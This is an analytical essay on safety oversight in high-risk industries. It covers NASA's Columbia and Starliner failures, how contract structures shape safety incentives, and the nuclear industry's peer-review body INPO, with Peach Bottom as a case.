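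This could happen without anyone hiding anything. Every Shuttle flight produced anomalies, so one more did not stand out, and a flight with damage was often followed by several without. Managers worked to a tight schedule and budget, and postponed work on problems that did not seem urgent. The senior officials who reviewed each launch relied on summaries from the same engineers. These summaries became shorter at each level, so the officials kept confirming the original judgment. Vaughan stresses that managers and engineers thought they had made the flights safe because they had followed the procedures.

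Her reading implies that firing the people involved would not have prevented the next accident. By 2003, NASA had changed its administrators, its center directors and many of its procedures, but it still lost Columbia, which suggests that replacing managers was not enough.

### The refused pictures of Columbia's wing

The Shuttle's large external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. The design rules did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. But foam had damaged the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA came to treat this as a maintenance issue. A larger piece of foam, from a ramp near the tank's attachment to the orbiter, came off on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. When one struck a booster in October 2002, managers for the first time declined to classify such a loss as an in-flight anomaly. They assigned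 someone to investigate it, with a deadline after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight.

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later a piece of foam hit its left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the same report, uses emails, logs and interviews to reconstruct what followed. NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Their head asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at the launch site, whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit.

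Boeing engineers worked through the holiday weekend with a formula called Crater, which estimates how deep a piece of debris will dig into a tile. Engineers had tested it on objects of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in tests with small objects and ignored the tile's stronger bottom layer. Much depended on where the foam had hit, which they could learn only from a picture.

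On 21 January the engineers assessing the damage agreed to ask for pictures. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team, emailed his managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The next morning Hale, acting on the earlier requests, called the Defense Department, but NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She never asked the engineers who were analyzing the strike, and she later said publicly that she had not known they wanted pictures.

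According to notes from that day, Ham dropped the request on the grounds that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. NASA had not checked this during the flight. When the board later asked it to study a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis*, which was being prepared for its own mission, NASA found the rescue challenging but feasible. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be. Ham was also responsible for preparing the next launch, which a serious foam problem would delay.

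A manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations, told the engineers that they would get pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". When the board later asked the engineers what that meant, most shrugged. They could not prove the need without the pictures. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and recalling the NASA posters that told staff to speak up about safety. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. On 23 January a flight director wrote to the crew that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it. *Columbia* broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

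This time safety staff attended the meetings, but they mostly listened and agreed. On 22 January a safety manager at headquarters spoke to Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, about a possible request for pictures. O'Connor said he would defer to the Shuttle's managers.

### Rule-followers and rule-breakers

The repetition supports Vaughan's argument, since different people had made the same kind of mistake. But this support is not fully independent, because she worked on the board's staff and largely wrote the report's chapter comparing the two accidents. The earlier parts of the report, on the budget and the flight itself, are better evidence.

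They also partly support the simpler explanation. Program rules required the mission's management team to meet every day, but it met five times in sixteen days. Its members relied on an influential tile specialist who was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, where the foam had hit. The day before the request was canceled, Ham wrote that the reasoning NASA had used to keep flying after the October strike "was lousy then and still is". She saw that the argument was bad but seems to have worried mainly about what it meant for the next launch. Vaughan acknowledges that managers ignored the rules they enforced on the engineers. But the belief that foam was harmless came out of NASA's formal reviews long before Ham's team was formed.

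After the report came out, Vaughan gave a talk at NASA headquarters about changing the agency's culture. Two administrators then pointed out to her that in both accidents an engineer had pushed hard to prevent a disaster but backed down when managers resisted. They asked why the solution was not to replace those engineers.

### A technical authority with its own money

The board proposed taking decisions about acceptable risk away from the Shuttle program. A new technical authority would set the program's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, do its own hazard analysis and independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the Shuttle's safety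 staff, as the Rogers Commission had recommended 17 years earlier.

The waivers show why the board wanted an independent safety authority. NASA had a list of parts whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them were flying under waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The program that granted them also had to meet the launch schedule. Under the board's plan, someone not responsible for the schedule would have classified the October foam strike.

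As evidence that this would work, the board compared NASA with three organizations that manage dangerous technology well. Two were the Navy's reactor and submarine safety programs, which do not let a program manager waive requirements alone. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that checks Air Force rockets from the design stage onward and certifies that each is ready to launch. Rockets in the Air Force program failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the maturity of the rockets and how much the customer was willing to pay. The board also chose its three examples because they had succeeded and did not look for organizations that had failed despite having independent checkers, so the comparison cannot show how much the independence contributed.

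### Would independence have been enough?

NASA had several people and bodies with some independence, but they did not prevent the accidents. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned in a 1985 report that the Shuttle was still experimental and that NASA should stop treating it as a routine vehicle. NASA ignored the warning. In 1996, when NASA was handing most Shuttle operations to one contractor, the same panel concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. O'Connor's office was outside the Shuttle program and had to sign the certificate for every flight. At the review before the next launch after the October strike, he asked for an assessment of the danger from foam. But his office depended on the program's analysis, so he had little evidence of his own to challenge its managers' opinion.

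These cases suggest that independent checkers need their own engineers and test data as well as the power to stop a flight. The Shuttle's safety offices lacked both. The board's plan would have supplied them, so the earlier failures are not evidence against the plan.

Money and political promises are a harder problem for the board's argument. The Shuttle program's purchasing power fell by 40 percent in the decade before *Columbia*, partly because the end of the Cold War had weakened NASA's claim on Congress. In 2001 NASA planned to deliver an important section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to that date. By December 2002 managers expected to miss it by a month or two, but kept it as the target. Headquarters would also fund the new technical authority, so even an authority independent of the Shuttle program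 would have got its budget from the people most committed to the deadline.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders had "set the *Columbia* accident in motion" with their past decisions. Yet, as Vaughan points out, the chapter about those decisions made no recommendations. Elsewhere the board asked NASA for a flight schedule that matched its resources, as the Rogers Commission had in 1986.

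Schedule pressure did not always prevail, however. In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded the whole Shuttle fleet because of technical problems found during maintenance, although this used up most of its schedule reserve. The safety staff were no more independent then. NASA could accept a delay when everyone agreed that a fault was dangerous, but schedule pressure did harm when the danger was ambiguous. An outside authority would be most useful in ambiguous cases, provided it could order the tests to settle them.

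This test probably gives different answers for the two *Columbia* decisions. Taking pictures of the wing would have required some maneuvering and interrupted the crew's experiments. Rocha's team wanted the pictures, and an independent authority with the power to order them would probably have done so. Grounding the Shuttle after the October strike would have been much more disruptive, because it would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its agreed limit. Nobody had tested what a large piece of foam would do to the front of a wing, and with the same poor data, an independent authority might well have let the Shuttle fly.

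### Starting from a known failure

The *Columbia* investigators knew that foam had destroyed the shuttle, so every earlier foam strike looked like a warning. The people who approved the flights had to pick out the foam problem from thousands of waivers and the many anomalies on every mission. The board was aware of this and tried to reconstruct the decisions as they had looked at the time, but it studied only the two faults that had killed people. NASA must also have come to accept many faults that never caused harm, and nobody counted them. Without that count, it is impossible to say how often the normalization of deviance ends in disaster, or whether independent checkers would stop the right flights.

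What investigators find also depends, to some extent, on what they look for. Brown cites the historian Peter Galison, who argues that accident investigators are under pressure to find a single point of blame, because officials need someone to hold responsible and something to fix. Brown adds that the Shuttle investigators explained managers' decisions by their history and culture but treated engineering as if it had neither. By his account, Boeing's engineers did not know the limits of Crater partly because a computer now did calculations their predecessors had done by hand. An independent authority staffed by engineers with the same training could have made the same mistake.

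Critics had made the case for independence before the *Columbia* accident, so it does not rest only on hindsight. The 1990 auditors and the 1999 team both found that the safety organization was not independent enough, and the 1999 team also warned that the goals of NASA's main contractor might conflict with the program's. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed that every launch should require three "keys", held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body.

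## Contractors and the terms of their contracts

Private firms built the capsule that burned on the launch pad in 1967, the boosters that destroyed *Challenger* and the tank whose foam brought down *Columbia*. Private firms also built the Navy's reactors, which have a far better record. Some of NASA's auditors and advisers therefore think safety depends less on who builds the machine than on what the contract pays for and how much of the work the state can still see and judge after signing it.

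### The same defect under three contracts

In a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract the government pays for any cost overrun, and in a fixed-price contract the contractor does. Under a service contract the government pays a price, usually fixed, for a result such as a seat on a flight to orbit, and the company owns and runs the vehicle.

Suppose a company is building a crew capsule and expects to spend $90 million and earn $10 million. Late in the work, a technician notices that the seals in a fuel valve swell after long contact with the propellant. New seals and the tests to prove them would cost $8 million.

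| | Cost-plus-fixed-fee | Fixed-price | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the finished capsule | The agency | The agency | The company |
| Who pays for the new seals | The agency | The company | The company |
| Company's profit after the repair | $10 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| What the agency's engineers can see | Most of the work, because they approve the costs | Whatever the specification and agreed inspections cover | Whatever the contract gives them a right to see |

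Under the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the manager loses nothing by reporting the seals and has to explain them to be reimbursed. But the company would still earn its fixed fee of $10 million if the repair cost $20 million, so it has little reason to be quick or thrifty.

Under a fixed-price contract, the manager has a strong reason to argue that the swelling is harmless. The agency can insist on the specification only if it covers swelling and an inspector sees the valve. If the agency wants something the specification does not mention, the company can charge extra.

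A service contract makes it easiest for the agency to remain unaware of the seals. It also gives the company more to lose, because the company hopes to sell more flights. If the seals have a 2 percent chance of destroying a capsule, and losing one would cost the company $300 million in future business, the expected loss is $6 million (0.02 × $300 million), which is less than the cost of the repair. If the company would lose $500 million, the expected loss is $10 million, which is more than the cost of the repair. The 2 percent is the company's own estimate, and neither expected loss includes the potential harm to the crew.

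Real contracts are more complicated than this, and many engineers would report a problem with the seals whatever their contract's terms. A customer who knows the work can also make up for a bad incentive, as the Navy does by inspecting the reactor components it buys at a fixed price.

### North American Aviation in 1965

Repaying a company's costs removes one reason to cut corners, but it does not make the company careful. In the mid-1960s North American Aviation was building both the Apollo spacecraft and the second stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, with NASA repaying its costs. Both projects were late and over budget. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, led a team that spent two weeks reviewing the company. The team's findings are known as the *Phillips Report* (1965).

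The company's cost estimate for ten rocket stages had more than tripled, although NASA had cut hardware from the program. Phillips thought the division could do better work with fewer people. One might expect overstaffing when the customer pays for all the workers. The factory was shipping hardware with thousands of hours of work left to do, and the company's inspectors were missing many defects that NASA's inspectors then caught. George Mueller, who headed human spaceflight at NASA, wrote to the company's president that it had spent four and a half years and more than half a billion dollars on the rocket stage without firing one that had its flight systems.

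The fee gave the company nothing to gain by hiding bad work, but the company still let a lot of it through, and government inspectors who knew what to look for protected against it. Phillips wanted the company to tighten its own inspections and stop expecting "step-by-step direction from NASA". He also recommended that NASA go ahead with its plan to move the spacecraft to an incentive contract, which ties the fee to results. For the rocket stage, he advised waiting until the project was under control.

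Thirteen months later the Apollo 1 crew died in a capsule built by North American. Phillips had written mainly about schedules, costs and workmanship, and NASA itself had chosen the pure-oxygen cabin, so the review was not an ignored fire warning. But NASA did a poor job of passing the findings to its own leaders. Its administrator, James Webb, apparently did not learn of the report until after the fire.

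### From oversight to insight

In 1996 the Space Flight Operations Contract put most Shuttle operations under a single company, United Space Alliance. Until then NASA had relied heavily on oversight, in which government staff inspect a contractor's work directly. Under the new contract the company would in principle oversee production, safety and cost itself, while NASA would inspect less and follow the work through reviews and metrics, an approach known as "insight".

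The change simplified NASA's dealings with its contractors, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought it had serious drawbacks. NASA gave up tens of thousands of mandatory inspections by government staff. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones moved into management roles to monitor the contract, just as the amount of monitoring increased. NASA came to rely on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to find, track and resolve problems. The board concluded that these changes had made the safety system both weaker and more complicated.

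The damage took time to show. In 1999 an outside team that examined the Shuttle found that problems on the shop floor were not reaching managers and that the systems for tracking problems and waivers had gaps. Staff were also being told to cut costs and jobs while flying more often. A delay like this is plausible because engineers who once inspected the hardware know what a metric leaves out, and an agency can rely on that knowledge for some years, until they leave.

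It is hard to say how much the contract contributed to the loss of *Columbia*. The engineers who discounted the warning from their own damage formula worked for Boeing, a subcontractor, and NASA had few people of its own who could check their work. But NASA managers canceled the request for pictures of the wing, which no contract required them to do.

### Starliner

After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA depended on Russian spacecraft to reach the International Space Station. To replace the Shuttle, NASA went further than it had in 1996. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX, under which the companies would develop and own their spacecraft and NASA would buy flights. It wanted two suppliers so that it could still fly if one ran into trouble.

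Tests before the first uncrewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in 2019, showed that its thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had proved they could stand. Thrusters failed on that flight and on a second uncrewed flight in 2022. According to Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, investigators of those flights often stopped before finding the direct cause and settled for a fix or an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the risk for a flight with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams.

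Starliner took off with its crew on 5 June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. Flight controllers and the crew recovered four thrusters, and the capsule docked. Seven of the eight manifolds that distribute helium in the propulsion system also leaked during the mission. After weeks of argument, NASA sent the capsule home empty in September, and another thruster failed during its descent. One more failure on the same axis would have killed anyone aboard. The astronauts, whose test flight was supposed to last eight to fourteen days, came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

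On 19 February 2026 NASA released a roughly 300-page report by an independent investigation team and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category covers the loss of both Shuttles, but also any accident with more than $2 million in damage and any unexpected loss of controlled flight. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, recounts the three root causes the investigators named, none of them a faulty part. NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the program had left it without enough data and knowledge to accept the spacecraft as a service. Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making the parts function together, was inadequate. And the NASA office running the program wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk.

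One design flaw illustrates the first cause. NASA required the system that brings Starliner out of orbit to keep working after two failures. SpaceQ (2026), citing the investigators' summary, reported that the design had not met this requirement since early development, but that nobody identified the problem until just before the crewed launch.

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports Isaacman's explanation that NASA's "limited-touch" management had left the agency without the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". Boeing might doubt his neutrality, since he had twice flown to space on SpaceX's capsule as a private astronaut, but the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, and he put much of the blame on NASA for accepting the vehicle and launching the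 crew.

Boeing has also absorbed more than $2 billion in extra costs. In the invented example, a company in that position would resist every additional test. But the investigators did not list Boeing's losses among the root causes, so the link between the fixed price and the weak testing is plausible but unproven. Some of the people they interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. This resembled the night before the *Challenger* launch, but this time the doubters got their way and the crew stayed on the station.

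Better contractual access might not have been enough. In June 2026 NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal auditor, published *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The auditors found that the contract gave NASA a limited right to see Boeing's data from flight simulator training, but NASA never used this right and therefore did not fully analyze the simulation failures. They thought NASA had been overconfident because Boeing had long experience in spaceflight and was using parts that had flown before. NASA had also accepted launch dates that Boeing could not meet. The investigation team found that a launch date had been less than six months away for a total of 41 months in the five years before the flight, which probably left staff little time to ask for old simulator records.

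### The safety panel's verdict on service contracts

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had approved the 1996 contract, was much more critical of the new ones. Safety+Health's *NASA advisory panel looks at contractor safety, Mars mission risks* describes the 2024 report, in which the panel said that a service contract's effect on safety depends on whether NASA or the contractor takes responsibility for each risk. In its 2025 report, published in February 2026, the panel found that nobody had been clear enough about who was responsible for each risk on Starliner.

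In a passage that SpaceQ quotes, the panel wrote that NASA remained accountable for the astronauts' safety, but that this was "at times at odds with the 'services contract' mentality". The panel attributed the problem to using such contracts for machines that were still under development. An airline ticket is a service contract that works well because thousands of flights and a separate regulator have already tested the aircraft. Starliner had neither a long flight record nor a finished design, and NASA, the buyer, also had to certify it as safe for people.

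Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the panel examined both Starliner and SpaceX's capsule, Dragon. The panel found that the contracts' structure directly influenced how many engineers worked on verification and how open the companies were. It asked NASA to choose contracts that give the agency as much technical insight and oversight as its responsibility for risk requires. Four years earlier, before Starliner's crewed flight, the panel had recommended clearer criteria for deciding whether to make, manage or buy a system. Isaacman replied that NASA was already reviewing when to build, buy or purchase a service, and was turning some contractor jobs into government ones.

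That may be difficult, because the panel also expected NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960. A new contract can give NASA the right to see everything, but NASA also needs staff available to use that right.

### SpaceX under the same terms

The strongest evidence against blaming the contract is SpaceX, which had the same type of fixed-price contract from the same NASA office, for $1.6 billion less. NASA certified its capsule and rocket for people in 2020, and by June 2026 NASA OIG counted twelve crewed missions. If a hands-off contract were enough to produce a dangerous spacecraft, SpaceX should have had Boeing's problems. Howell's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) quotes the auditors as saying that SpaceX had "a variety of its own technical challenges" in the early days, but SpaceX solved them well enough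 to fly.

Twelve safe flights cannot establish a very low risk. A spacecraft with a 5 percent chance of disaster on each flight would complete twelve in a row slightly more often than not (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). SpaceX's record shows that the contract allowed a capable company to succeed, which is much more than critics of such contracts might have expected. Boeing did not supervise its subcontractors closely enough, so some of the difference between the two companies' results came from the companies themselves. NASA's faith in Boeing's reputation may have widened that difference, since customers tend to check suppliers they trust less closely.

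NASA's policy of having two suppliers both helped and hurt safety. Managers were tempted to accept a weak Starliner because grounding it would leave them with only one spacecraft. But the policy also let them bring the astronauts home on a different vehicle, an option the Shuttle's managers did not have ready in January 2003. Now that Starliner is grounded, NASA relies on SpaceX alone for American flights to the station. If Dragon develops an ambiguous fault, NASA will be under more pressure to accept it than it was with Starliner. Isaacman said NASA should scrutinize a contractor regardless of its past success.

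NASA's other contracts of this kind have had mixed results, but they have been better at controlling prices than at making companies do everything a cautious customer would want. SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing landers for the next Moon missions, which they will own. Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs* reports that by March 2026 SpaceX's contract had grown by 6 percent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent, small increases compared with the tripled estimates of 1965. But the same audit found that NASA was not making the companies' uncrewed test flights match real missions closely enough, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. NASA was also not making sure that SpaceX's lander would meet the manual control requirement. One of NASA's two spacesuit suppliers dropped out, and Ex Terra's *NASA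 OIG* reports that auditors concluded the agency could no longer count on competition to control costs.

### Paying a private body to check

The government can hire one contractor to check what others build. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded nonprofit, certifies the Air Force's rockets but sells none, so it gains nothing when a doubtful one flies.

The gap between the Air Force's failure rate of 2.9 percent and the commercial rate of 14.6 percent does not measure the value of the corporation's checks. The rockets' maturity and the customers' budgets may differ, and commercial customers can insure their satellites, so they may reasonably choose a cheaper, riskier rocket. The type of contract could also matter, because a company that recovers its costs has less reason to resist a checker's demands. To measure the checks' value, investigators would have to compare launches of the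 same model of rocket, under similar contracts, with and without the corporation's certification.

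## Commercial nuclear power and the case for firms policing one another under a regulator

The utilities that run America's power reactors have no expert customer like the Navy to inspect their work. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so they have a reason to put off repairs. Even so, no American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, and the plants run far more smoothly than they did then. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees gives much of the credit to a private body that the utilities set up after the accident to police one another, which he argues worked surprisingly well. He calls this "communitarian regulation". It is the strongest case that private firms can build a good safety culture, provided that one firm's accident threatens them all and a regulator backs up their policing of one another.

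### Promoter and regulator

*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), an NRC-sponsored history, describes how Congress opened reactor technology to private companies in 1954. They took it up slowly because coal and oil were cheap and nobody had shown that reactors could compete. By 1962 only six small, privately owned plants were supplying power. The Atomic Energy Commission was trying to create an industry that strict safety rules would have held back.

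Insurers also held the industry back, since together they would cover only $60 million of damage per plant. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped an owner's liability at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a levy on the industry. If an accident costs more than the private insurance will pay, every reactor owner in the country must now contribute, whoever caused it.

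Orders for nuclear plants picked up after 1963, when General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the plant but hoped it would attract other buyers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped making them. People called these "turnkey" plants because the utility had only to turn a key to start them. This arrangement prepared utilities poorly for running a reactor. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, many utility executives saw no difference between a nuclear plant and one that burned coal or oil. They watched the output and left others in the company to run the plant.

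Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, but its regulatory successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, continued to promote nuclear power. In 1979 one of its commissioners said that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the escaping cooling water. The operators, misled by a gauge reading that made the system seem too full, reduced the pumps' flow. They took more than two hours to realize that the reactor was losing its coolant, and part of the core melted.

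President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. NRC investigators had concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that the operators had not known they were losing coolant, and that the procedures were misleading. It did find a lack of professionalism in the control room, but it also found utilities whose executives cared mainly about output, and an industry that made little effort to learn from mishaps at other plants.

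Its findings on the NRC were harsher. The agency concentrated on equipment labeled "safety-related", and the utilities proposed the labels. The valve that stuck open was not labeled because a second valve behind it could close the line, and the second was not labeled because the first was in front of it. Shortly before the accident, an NRC inspector completed an inspection of the reactor by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. When a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC classed it as "generic" and kept licensing new plants while the problem remained unsolved, sometimes for years.

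The NRC had also missed a warning. In September 1977 operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor of the same make, had interrupted emergency cooling during a similar mishap. The NRC described the event to other utilities as a "valve malfunction" and left out what the operators had done. One inspector tried for five months in 1978 to get someone at the agency to take it seriously. He then went directly to two commissioners, who met with him a week before the Three Mile Island accident and thought the matter deserved a closer look.

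The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC as it stood could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It wanted to abolish the five-member board that ran the agency, but the board survived. The commission also told the utilities to "set and police" their own standards of excellence, because meeting the government's rules was not enough.

### Why a shared interest was not enough

Utilities had begun planning such a body within weeks of the accident, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit in Atlanta. They all had an interest in its success. Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor stayed shut until 1985, and public reaction to the accident helped halt the industry's expansion for three decades.

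But a shared interest does not by itself make each company careful. Suppose that a $10 million repair would remove a 1 percent chance of a serious accident. The accident would cost the plant's owner $500 million and each of 25 other utilities $100 million in lost business and new regulation. The owner's expected loss is $5 million (0.01 × $500 million), so the repair is not worth making for the owner alone. The other utilities' combined expected loss is $25 million (0.01 × 25 × $100 million), so the industry would gain if the repair were made. The utilities needed someone who could find the fault and press the owner to fix it.

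The example also shows a limit to self-policing, because it includes only the accident's cost to the utilities. They have no financial reason to weigh harm to a plant's neighbors unless courts, voters or a regulator make them pay for it.

### How INPO works

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, described a typical team of about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the others come from working plants for that one visit. The team spends two weeks studying plant data and two weeks on site, then a week or two writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president. On site, its members watch people work and observe how operators handle emergencies on a simulator. INPO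 discourages checklists because it doesn't want people to think that ticking boxes makes a plant safe.

The evaluation team measures the plant against standards that utilities helped to write and that often go beyond the NRC's rules. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the standards are deliberately hard to meet consistently. The plant must answer each criticism in writing, and the next team checks whether it has done what it promised. The evaluators also tell the utility's chief executive about concerns they cannot yet document.

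INPO then grades each plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a substantially reduced margin of safety. At a conference each year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the owners of plants with a 1. In 2011, about 40 percent of the 66 sites had a 1, most of the others had a 2, and between seven and ten had a 3 or 4. INPO has raised its standards over the years, while the share of plants with the top two grades has stayed about the same. A chief executive can therefore use the grades to see which plants lag behind, but not whether the industry has become safer.

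Members agree to keep the reports confidential and not to use them against competitors. When INPO warns other plants about a problem, it removes the name of the plant that had it. Grades still get out; for example, Bradshaw (2021), a union official, announced on his local's website that Nine Mile Point in New York had a grade of 2 and hoped for a 1.

INPO also oversees training. A separate accrediting board examines each plant's courses for operators, technicians and engineers, and can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Only two of the five members who sit on a case may come from utilities. Accreditation is the part of INPO's work closest to government regulation, because the NRC accepts it as a way for plants to meet its training rule.

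INPO's grades affect what utilities pay for insurance. Price-Anderson covers harm to the public but not the owner's own losses, such as a ruined reactor or the cost of replacement power. Utilities insure against those losses through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer's staff read the evaluations at INPO's office, and plants with good grades pay lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to convince the insurer that it had equally good oversight from someone else, and no utility has tried.

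If a member utility ignores INPO, INPO's president can appeal to the utility's chief executive and then to its directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would put the utility's insurance at risk. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

| | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Five commissioners whom the president appoints | A board of utility executives |
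| What it enforces | Federal rules | The industry's own, higher standards |
| Who sees its findings | The public | The utility, its property insurer and, on site, NRC inspectors |
| Strongest sanction | Fines, an order to shut, loss of license | Suspension of membership |

INPO cannot close a reactor, but it is backed by the threat of NRC action. It meets the NRC several times a year and tells the agency about serious problems at particular plants. If a utility fails to report a violation as the law requires, INPO must make sure the NRC is told.

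### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for power rests largely on events at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The fullest account is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the company's directors, which the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's team found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom, where managers were reluctant to enforce high standards because they expected headquarters to overrule them. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, and Pate told the chief executive, James Everett, that its standards were "unacceptably low". The *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, counts 431 shortfalls in that evaluation. The company was defensive. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods, Pate went to Philadelphia and complained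 that the company had not trained them on similar mistakes at other plants. That autumn the grade improved to a 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers, one for each shift, to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when that had no effect, they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses later described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

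The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wrote that an INPO rating of 5 triggers a shutdown and that INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC's shutdown order. Pate's letter supports neither statement for Peach Bottom. The plant ran for more than a year after its first 5. Engineers' reports to the NRC led to its closure, after more than two years of private warnings from INPO had changed little.

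INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan that blamed the operators, without properly consulting the panel. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the directors that the plan would not last because nothing basic had changed at headquarters. In September the NRC's commissioners refused to accept that the trouble was confined to the plant, and INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When INPO's evaluators came to see Everett in October, he asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

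In his letter to the directors, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had punished people at the plant but nobody at headquarters, and that its reorganization had moved the same managers to new posts. He asked that copies go to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC's leaders. Austin sent the NRC its copy on 29 January 1988 with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, by September.

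The timing suggests that Pate's letter helped remove the company's leaders. But by then the plant had earned nothing for ten months, and the NRC had rejected an explanation that did not blame headquarters. INPO could tell the directors who was responsible, and the NRC had made it too expensive for them to ignore this. Publicity may also have helped, since the letter became public before Austin resigned, though Pate had marked it private and confidential.

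Pate also criticized the company for planning too many outside checks on its managers. Like Naval Reactors, he thought layers of independent reviewers would weaken the people directly responsible. He even suggested that the operators' resentment of the General Electric engineers had made their behavior worse. That may be true, but those engineers were outsiders, and without them the NRC might not have learned what the operators were doing.

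### What the public does not see

INPO's officials say plants would be less candid if outsiders could read the evaluations, and utilities would aim to satisfy the rules and avoid criticism rather than excel. This is plausible, since a plant manager who expects newspapers to publish every weakness will disclose fewer of them. A federal court accepted a version of this argument in 1990, when it let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on operating problems.

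The arrangement could leave people who lived near reactors uninformed about safety problems. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a General Accounting Office report requested by two congressmen, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it did find about twelve cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One concerned relief valves that workers had set wrongly at three plants. The utilities knew about the problem, but the public may not have. The auditors recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO did.

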